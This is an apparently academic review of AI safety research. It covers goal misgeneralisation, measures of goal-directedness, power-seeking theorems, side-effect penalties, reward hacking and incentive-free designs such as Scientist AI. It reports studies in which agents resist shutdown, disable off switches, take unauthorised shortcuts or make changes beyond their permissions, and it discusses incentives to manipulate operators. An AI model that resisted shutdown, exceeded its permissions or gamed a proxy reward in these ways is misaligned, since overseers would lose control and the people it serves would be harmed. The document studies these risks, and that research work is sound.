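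Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than what the reward measured. An agent that fell into every pit would instead show a failure of capability. In one game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the delay lowered their discounted reward. The agents had learned to pursue keys as a goal, when keys were only useful for opening chests.

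The reward function was correct in all these experiments, and the failure came from the training levels. When coins were placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that placing coins randomly within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

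Success rates can make the problem hard to see. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the small difference could be due to the standard agent's skill at staying alive. It is also uncertain what exactly such agents pursue. Langosco and colleagues considered "move right" and "move to the wall at the end" as explanations, and favoured "move right" only after further experiments.

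### Measures of goal-directedness

If researchers could define goal-directedness precisely, a verifier might be able to prove that a network is not goal-directed, or at least that it does not pursue some dangerous outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy on finding that its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, a mouse that is after cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials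 to learn this, while a ball that always rolls right will keep rolling right.

The method can also distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the experimenters make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into algorithms that identify the decisions and goals in a system. They prove the algorithms correct under five assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every change and that the experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

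By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts. This is a problem for verifiers, who usually have only the finished network to examine. Agency in this sense depends on what training would have produced in a different world, so testing a large model for it might require retraining the model for every change. Language models can adapt to changes described in their prompts, which would avoid retraining, but experimenters would still have to choose the variables and try a very large number of combinations.

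MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour. Consider a mouse that can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. For each level of success, their method takes the most random policy that achieves it. In a single decision, these policies have the form

π(a) ∝ exp( β · E[U | a] )

Here U is the supposed utility function. The mouse chooses at random if β = 0 and always takes the best action as β approaches infinity. The method finds the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour and compares that prediction with a coin toss:

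MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

Under maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell as policies became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

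A high score may reveal little about which goal an agent has, as the delivery robot shows. The robot has one real choice, and if it always takes the short corridor, it scores 0.69 for the goal of maximising its discounted reward. It also scores 0.69 for the goal of breaking the vase, because the short corridor is the best route for that too, and for the goal of keeping the vase whole, because the measure gives equal credit for reliably achieving the worst result. Only a richer environment, in which these goals require different actions, could distinguish them.

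Instrumental goals cause a similar problem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are related to a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. So a high score for acquiring resources would not show whether an agent pursued them for their own sake.

Computing maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) may be intractable in large environments, and the result depends on which variables the researchers measure. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so a language model's score for the text it writes reveals very little. A low score can mean only that the researchers did not measure the relevant variable. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a single different action at the start leads them to different places. A verifier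 could prove that MEG is below 0.1 for a particular goal in a small MDP, but this would not rule out another goal or different behaviour in a new environment.

Neither definition separates a lack of goal-directedness from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to do so by comparing an agent's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

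GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

In one study, researchers asked models to build tall towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only with noise. Separate tests showed how accurately each model could estimate a height. A model's score is its actual improvement over random towers divided by the improvement it was capable of. If random towers average 15 cm, and a model that could manage 18 cm builds towers of 17 cm, its score is 2/3. Most models from spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The score measures how fully a model pursues a goal it was given, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody gave it.

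Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their example, a mouse in a simple maze behaves the same way whether its goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and one can always describe the goal in finer detail. With two mice that react to each other, each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially. They also doubt that looking inside a network solves the problem, since the researcher still has to decide what counts as one goal. A verifier can still use these measures, because every proof is relative to a model that somebody chose, but "this network has no dangerous goals" cannot serve as a specification until someone defines what counts as a goal.

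### From optimal agents to trained ones

Past behaviour may not determine what an agent will do next, even if the agent is optimal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. All of these do well on B, but only half do well on A. The system then treats patients who all take another drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has observed how the other 60 per cent would respond with their blood pressure corrected, so B could succeed in 40 to 100 per cent of patients, and A in 20 to 80 per cent. Bellot and colleagues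 construct two internal models that fit the training data equally well. In one, B succeeds in 80 per cent of patients and A in 20 per cent, while in the other, A succeeds in 80 per cent and B in 40 per cent. Observers cannot tell which model the system has learned, so they cannot predict its choice.

In the simplest case of their theorem, observers can rule out a decision exactly when the worst outcome the data allow for some alternative is better than the best outcome they allow for that decision. When this condition holds, an optimal agent is guaranteed not to make that decision, but training does not establish that the agent is optimal.

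Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the power-seeking theorems to trained agents. They define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both training-compatible. They then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

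Suppose shutdown is optimal under one of these goals. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can revisit some other states repeatedly. If it can collect the reward of such a state often enough, shutdown is optimal only when the shutdown reward is higher. Swapping the two rewards gives the higher one to the state that the agent can revisit, so shutdown is no longer optimal. The swap doesn't change the reward of any state from training, so the new goal is also training-compatible.

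If there are n suitable states, the retargetability theorem of Turner and Tadepalli implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With γ = 0.9, a room is suitable if the delivery robot can reach it within 22 steps and then stay there. In a new building with nine such rooms, at least nine in ten of the compatible goals would lead the robot to avoid shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result:

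- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Training selects this goal at random from the compatible ones.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high enough.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Some of these assumptions are technical, but others affect the conclusion. If the robot lost some reward at every step, shutdown would end the losses and often be the best choice. The assumption of a random goal is the hardest to defend. Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of misgeneralisation in repeated training runs, which suggests that learning algorithms tend to produce particular goals. The proof also allows any rearrangement of rewards among unseen states, but a network that has learned to go to mail rooms will probably treat a new mail room much like the old ones.

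Restricting the count to compatible goals partly answers Thorstad's objection to counting permutations, but it does not help with states that training never reached. Tarsney notes that results that rely on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to instrumental convergence as a general thesis. The theorem shows that many goals can be compatible with good behaviour in training and that, under its assumptions, most of them favour avoiding shutdown, but it does not give the probability that a particular trained agent will avoid shutdown.

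### Evidence from language-model agents

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether language-model agents break rules when this helps with an assigned task. It gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent that had to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget could move credits from another team without the required approval.

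The agents showed such behaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official procedure could not succeed, the number of cases rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference.

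This pattern suggests that usefulness is part of the cause, because an agent that took shortcuts out of habit would take useless ones about as often. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users, and say that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The agents were pursuing short, assigned tasks, whereas the thesis is about many final goals leading to the same long-term pursuit of resources. Language-model agents also sometimes resist being shut down, replaced or restricted. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found rates from 4 to 64 per cent across the 15 models they tested. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that existing evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions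 to the test scenarios.

Some behaviour that looks instrumental serves no purpose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

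Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs used to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and some of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's actions broadly fitted this map. This is evidence that the model represents where it has to go, but it does not identify a function that the model maximises, which the theorems on instrumental goals would need.

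## Side goals: specifying what the agent must not do on the way

An agent that reliably pursues its assigned goal can still cause damage on the way, because people rarely put everything they care about into the goal. The delivery robot's reward, for example, covers only the parcel. Designers can add side goals, which are extra goals or constraints that limit how the agent does the task or what else it changes. A verifier can prove that an agent satisfies the side goals designers specify, but it cannot add any they forgot.

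### What a task description leaves out

In a standard example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. The paper suggests that designers usually want a task done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but that wouldn't cover harm to the lamps, cables, wet paint and people in the same building.

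Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the ideal reward into two parts:

R = R_task + R_env

R_task describes the job, and R_env describes how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the job is. Designers can specify R_task relatively easily because they built the agent for that job, but R_env has to cover everything else that could happen. Specifying R_env is related to the frame problem in classical AI, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so "leave things as they are" is a crude approximation of R_env.

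According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), natural-language instructions also underspecify goals, and language-model agents in 2023 sometimes filled the gaps with faulty assumptions that led to risky actions.

### Penalties and constraints

Suppose the robot's designers subtract a flat penalty c when the vase breaks, without discounting it. The two routes then have these values at γ = 0.9:

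Short: γ² − 0.1c = 0.81 − 0.1c

Long: γ⁴ ≈ 0.656

The robot prefers the long corridor only if the penalty c is greater than about 1.54. Below this threshold, it breaks the vase with probability 0.1, as it would without a penalty. Above the threshold, that probability is 0. At the threshold, every mixture of the two routes is equally good. No penalty therefore makes the robot prefer a breakage probability of 0.01, although the best policy within the designers' limit has exactly that probability.

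The threshold also depends on details that have nothing to do with how much anyone values the vase.

| Situation | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| As described | 1.54 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Long corridor takes six steps | 2.79 |
| Vase breaks with probability 0.05 | 3.08 |
| Parcel is worth 10 | 15.4 |

A penalty of 2 keeps the robot safe in the original building. But if furniture in the long corridor adds two steps to the detour, the robot goes back to the short corridor and its 10 per cent risk. A penalty still lets the robot trade safety for reward, so a penalty alone does not guarantee any bound on the risk.

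A penalty of c does limit the probability of breaking the vase to at most 1/c if the agent is optimal, its total reward before penalties lies between 0 and 1, and some available policy never breaks the vase. This is because the optimal policy must score at least as well after penalties as the policy that never breaks the vase. A penalty of 100 would then guarantee the 0.01 limit in any building that meets these conditions. But a trained network may not be optimal, in which case the argument fails.

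A constrained MDP states the limit directly. It adds a cost function to the MDP and poses the problem

maximise V(π) subject to E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where cₖ is the cost after k steps. If breaking the vase costs 1, the expected cost of a trip is the probability of a breakage, and d = 0.01 gives the designers' limit. The robot then takes the long corridor on at least nine trips in ten, however long the detour.

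The wording of a constraint still matters. A limit of 0.01 on the probability of breakage per delivery allows a 63 per cent chance of at least one breakage in 100 independent deliveries. A limit on the expected number of broken vases also allows rare disasters, such as breaking 100 vases on one trip in 10,000. The temporal-logic formula G ¬broken forbids any breakage, but in a building without a long corridor, a robot could satisfy it only by never delivering.

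Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but no value of c makes minimising cos x + c sin x give that answer. As c increases, the minimiser jumps from π/2, which violates the limit, to 0, which satisfies it but makes cos x larger than necessary. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise give a reinforcement learning problem in which no weighted sum of rewards can induce the best policy.

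Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints help with accountability, because anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible change. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit softer preferences, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a system may satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data.

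Constraints work best for harms that designers can name. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A general constraint that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid it from breaking an egg, however high the reward. A penalty would let the agent break eggs for an omelette while discouraging it from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

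Designers can also rank the two goals. An earlier method put the task first and reduced side effects only within a "slack", an allowed loss of performance. With a slack of 0.1, the robot must keep a value of at least 0.71, so it still has to use the short corridor on 35 per cent of trips and breaks the vase with probability 0.035. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the order, so that the agent pursues its own objective only by choosing among acceptable actions.

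The penalty's weight can also be adjusted during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise it after each harmful outcome and lower it otherwise, and prove that the long-run average of harm converges to at most a chosen target. The proof assumes that someone can observe each harm and that a sufficiently cautious agent causes almost none. Because the guarantee covers only the long-run average, it does not ensure that the agent avoids any particular harm.

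### General measures of impact

Instead of naming every harm, designers can penalise change in general. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward as

r(s, a) − β · d(s_new; s′)

Here s_new is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

A simple deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

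R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᵣᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

For example, suppose the model omits the parcel and the delivery robot can move freely among its six positions. There are 12 states, six with the vase whole and six with it broken. The robot can eventually reach all 12 while the vase is whole, but only six once it has broken. With γᵣ = 1, breaking the vase has a deviation of 6/12 = 0.5. If there were two vases and 24 states, breaking one would have a deviation of 0.5 and breaking both 0.75. The designers still have to choose β. If the robot incurs the penalty once, it takes the long corridor only if β is above about 3.1.

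Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced it, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use this form:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The designers supply n auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn under the i-th function after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves it, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will often preserve the things people care about.

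Relative reachability penalises only losses of ability, whereas AUP also penalises gains. The difference matters when doing nothing would lead to shutdown. An agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalise this. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also prevent an agent from making desirable changes.

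### Baselines and their side effects

Impact measures can create bad incentives of their own, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | What it represents | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent acted | Interference |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Ignores harm that inaction would also cause |

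Interference means preventing changes that have nothing to do with the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Under the starting-state baseline, eating the sushi would count as a deviation, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

Offsetting means undoing the results of the task. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a continuing deviation from the inaction baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

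Stepwise inaction removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. It needs a forecast to catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. It also assumes that inaction is safe, which is false when the agent is driving on a winding road. If doing nothing leads to a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

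Lindner and colleagues add that some offsetting is desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Stepwise inaction with a forecast penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't remove that penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. In 2021 they considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

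### Experiments with impact measures

Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. In the sushi world, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, while agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0. With the stepwise inaction baseline, agents using either measure scored close to 1 in all three main environments. In the 2019 experiments by Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation (AUP) with a planning model passed all five tests, including not disabling an off switch. Relative reachability with its original settings failed two. A version of AUP without a planning model also disabled the switch, because it missed the delayed effect.

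These worlds had at most dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. An agent has to build or remove some patterns, and its reward does not depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby. They tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On the removal task, in levels without random elements, the largest penalty cut damage to green patterns from 27 to 10 per cent of the maximum, but it also cut task completion from 76 to 53 per cent.

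The penalty did worse when yellow cells appeared at random. On the removal task, a mild penalty raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91 because the agent kept destroying new cells to restore the starting state, another case of interference. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, the smallest penalty cut its success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without reducing side effects.

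Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife in 2020 with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network learned from random exploration. On four tasks, side effects fell to about 28, 75, 63 and 39 per cent of an ordinary agent's. The AUP agent earned more reward than the ordinary one on two tasks, about as much on one and less on the other. With a large enough penalty, it stopped moving. These figures are test averages and don't establish a bound on side effects. The theorem in the 2019 paper guarantees only that the learning algorithm converges, not that the resulting agent avoids side effects.

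Recent studies of language-model agents have found the same trade-off. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examined agents that do favours for one another and may harm an absent team in the process. A penalty reduced the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a list of permissions instead of a measure of impact. For each of 201 office tasks, the benchmark lists the changes the user has authorised and counts every other change as a side effect. For example, an agent that has to answer a customer's email must not also comment on the linked internal ticket. Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8 per cent of runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent.

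Such a list of permitted changes is a hard constraint that a program can check exactly. This works because software can record every change to an email, calendar or ticket. It would not work for a robot, because nobody can list every physical effect the robot is permitted to have. The check also shows only whether the agent stayed within its permissions, and an authorised email can still do harm.

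### When optimising a proxy is safe

A reward function with a few side goals is still a proxy for what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving the proxy can never make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

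where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's values under the two functions. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or does not.

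The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic half the time has a value of 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen every time has a value of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The two functions therefore rank these two policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Their theorem covers finite MDPs with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum:

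J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small change in the policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem therefore also applies to smaller sets of policies that allow small changes in every direction, including the set of all nearly optimal policies.

One reply is to restrict the policies further. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The deterministic policies of a finite MDP form such a set. But the theorem does not guarantee that the designers' proxy is unhackable.

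Another reply is that the definition is too strict, as Skalse and colleagues partly concede. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy differs from the true reward only by undervaluing some excellent policy that training would never find. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

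The theorem is a reason to verify the policy as well as the reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. A proof that the robot's final policy keeps the breakage probability below 0.01 holds whether or not its reward was hackable.

### Features that the proxy omits

Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy can go wrong, but not how badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which an incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily low utility. They describe the world by L attributes, and the proxy includes only some of them.

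In an example based on theirs, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, so that utility is 16, and the system maximises only the first two as a proxy for utility. If it raises these together and lowers the other two together, utility climbs to 20 when all four equal 5, and an evaluation that stopped there would make the proxy look excellent. Utility then falls to about 14.1 as the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach 0.

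The theorem that utility falls without limit has these premises:

- People want more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states above any given utility level is closed and bounded.
- The proxy rises with each attribute it includes.
- The agent eventually pushes the proxy to its highest possible value, or without limit if it has none.
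- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these premises, optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The premises exclude cases where damage is limited, as in the example, where no attribute falls below 0. They also exclude cases where the omitted attribute does not compete with the task or the agent stops early.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy also matches people's utility for the attributes it includes, any gain under the proxy is then a gain in people's utility. This supports the idea behind impact measures, but the agent has to know which attributes to hold constant. The second is for people to update the proxy regularly to include the attributes that matter most at the time. Its guarantee requires the agent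 to change the world slowly enough, waste no resources and not hinder the updates.

A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an environment in which reaching a terminal goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then has to wait a very long time before it can get more. If the proxy also gives M/20 for staying at an instrumental goal on the way, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever. A small bonus for good behaviour on the way to a goal can therefore stop the agent from reaching it.

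### Power and manipulation as specifications

"The agent does not seek power" would be a useful side goal. But power concerns what an agent could do, while a reward or a temporal-logic formula about runs describes what happens. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that ordinary reward functions cannot express most such "modal" tasks. A verifier with a finite model can avoid this problem by computing each state's power in advance, labelling the high-power states, and checking that the agent never enters them.

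The value of the result depends on how power is defined. Under the averaging definition from the power-seeking theorems, a robot with a choice of three rooms has a power of 3/4, but 9/10 if the modeller divides each room into three places. With a limit of 0.8, the robot would pass in the first model and fail in the second. The definition also counts ordinary access to rooms as power, even when the robot needs it for its deliveries.

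Empowerment, an alternative measure, is the highest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state, or roughly how much control the agent has over what happens. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can stay the same when an agent loses one option and gains another, for example by destroying a vase and making some other state reachable. Turner and colleagues (2019) add that empowerment is too sensitive to how actions are encoded.

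AUP penalises large changes in the agent's abilities, so it discourages some ways of gaining power. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* observes that AUP protects only the agent's own options. An agent could take away a person's options without much affecting its own. Designers can instead forbid specific acts, such as disabling the switch or taking the spare battery. A verifier can check these rules exactly, but a rule against disabling the switch does not cover persuading somebody else to disable it.

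"The agent does not manipulate people" is even harder to specify. Suppose the robot can speak to the person at its off switch. A rule against false statements still allows it to mislead with selected truths. If the rule is that the person must decide as they would have if the robot had stayed silent, the robot can't warn them of a fire. A rule that the person's beliefs must become more accurate allows flattery and pressure. Causal definitions are based on whether the agent has an incentive to influence the decision, so they don't need to list the methods. But a verifier needs a world model that predicts how people respond to what the robot says in order to check any rule about the person's beliefs or decisions.

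## Proofs that an agent lacks a harmful incentive

Some researchers try to design agents that would gain nothing from disabling an off switch or misleading an operator, instead of forbidding harmful acts one by one. A proof that a design succeeds shows that, in a given world model, the unwanted behaviour never increases the agent's expected value. Such a proof does not rule out accidents, such as a robot damaging the wire of its off switch by running over it.

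### A learner that only reports a model

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) addresses a circular problem. A safe AI system has to know what people value, but only a powerful system can learn this accurately, and a powerful system may not be safe. Hibbard proposes a two-stage solution in which a first agent, π₆, learns a model of the world and the people in it, and only reports that model. A second agent then uses the model to act.

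π₆ receives a finite history h₀ of observations and actions. Among all programs q that might have produced the observations, it picks the one with the highest score:

λ(h₀) = argmax over q of P(h₀ | q) · 4^(−|q|)

P(h₀ | q) is the probability that q produces this history, and |q| is the length of q in bits. An extra bit raises the score only if it makes the history more than four times as probable. The search is finite because some program of length n lists the observations and scores 4⁻ⁿ, and every longer program scores lower.

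Hibbard states in Proposition 2 that π₆ reports this model accurately and takes no unintended instrumental actions. The score depends only on the program q and the history h₀, which is complete before the computation begins. Nothing π₆ reports can change h₀, so π₆ can maximise the score only by finding the best program. The history may contain enough information to work out how people will use the report, but π₆ makes no predictions, so it cannot choose a report for its effects.

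The proof depends on the fixed history and applies to an equation rather than a running program. A history of 1,000 binary observations may need a program of at least 1,000 bits to list it, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs up to that length, so no computer can search them all. A real learner has to approximate the search, so more memory and processing time would improve its score. The equation does not specify how the search program works, so it does not determine whether the learner tries to obtain these resources. It also does not determine which model the learner reports when two programs have the same score.

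The proof also does not cover the people who read π₆'s report. If π₆ watches the delivery robot and reports that the vase breaks on one trip in ten, the building's manager may move the vase. The report has then changed the building, although π₆ had no incentive to change it. Hibbard also needs somebody to take the actions recorded in h₀, and he gives this job to a group of human-level AI agents that he assumes are safe. The proposition does not cover the second-stage agent, which acts in the world to maximise a utility function.

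### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far more ambitious system based on a similar idea. Their "Scientist AI" would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a neural network that answers questions by averaging over those theories. Training would use a fixed dataset, so the system could improve its score only by changing its own parameters. The paper argues for this informally, without equations or a proof.

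Bengio and colleagues accept that a system's answers affect the world through the people who read them. Suppose someone asks whether the operator will switch the delivery robot off today. If the system answers "90 per cent", the operator gets nervous and switches it off with probability 0.9. If it answers "10 per cent", the operator relaxes and switches it off with probability 0.1. Both answers would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives, yet the choice largely determines whether the robot is switched off.

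Their remedy is to ask for the probability in a hypothetical world where nobody sees the answer. This question can have a single correct answer, but that answer may be wrong in the real world, where the operator does see it. The hypothetical world must also be consistent with the training data. If that world has probability zero, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective.

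A theory that explains the data might also contain hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that longer theories have a lower prior probability, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. But this penalty is small compared with the evidence in a large dataset, and it protects only against goals that do not improve the theory's fit. Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

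*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of this argument into theorems. One result is about an ideal predictor, which gives exactly the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. Its answers stay the same under any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the prior and on data that the past has already fixed. The predictor therefore cannot favour one of two equivalent futures for its consequences.

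This symmetry restricts the predictor only where such rearrangements exist. In one of the paper's examples, predictions influence a random walk on a line. A symmetrical predictor cannot steer the walk from both sides to a point on the right, but it can steer the walk to the middle.

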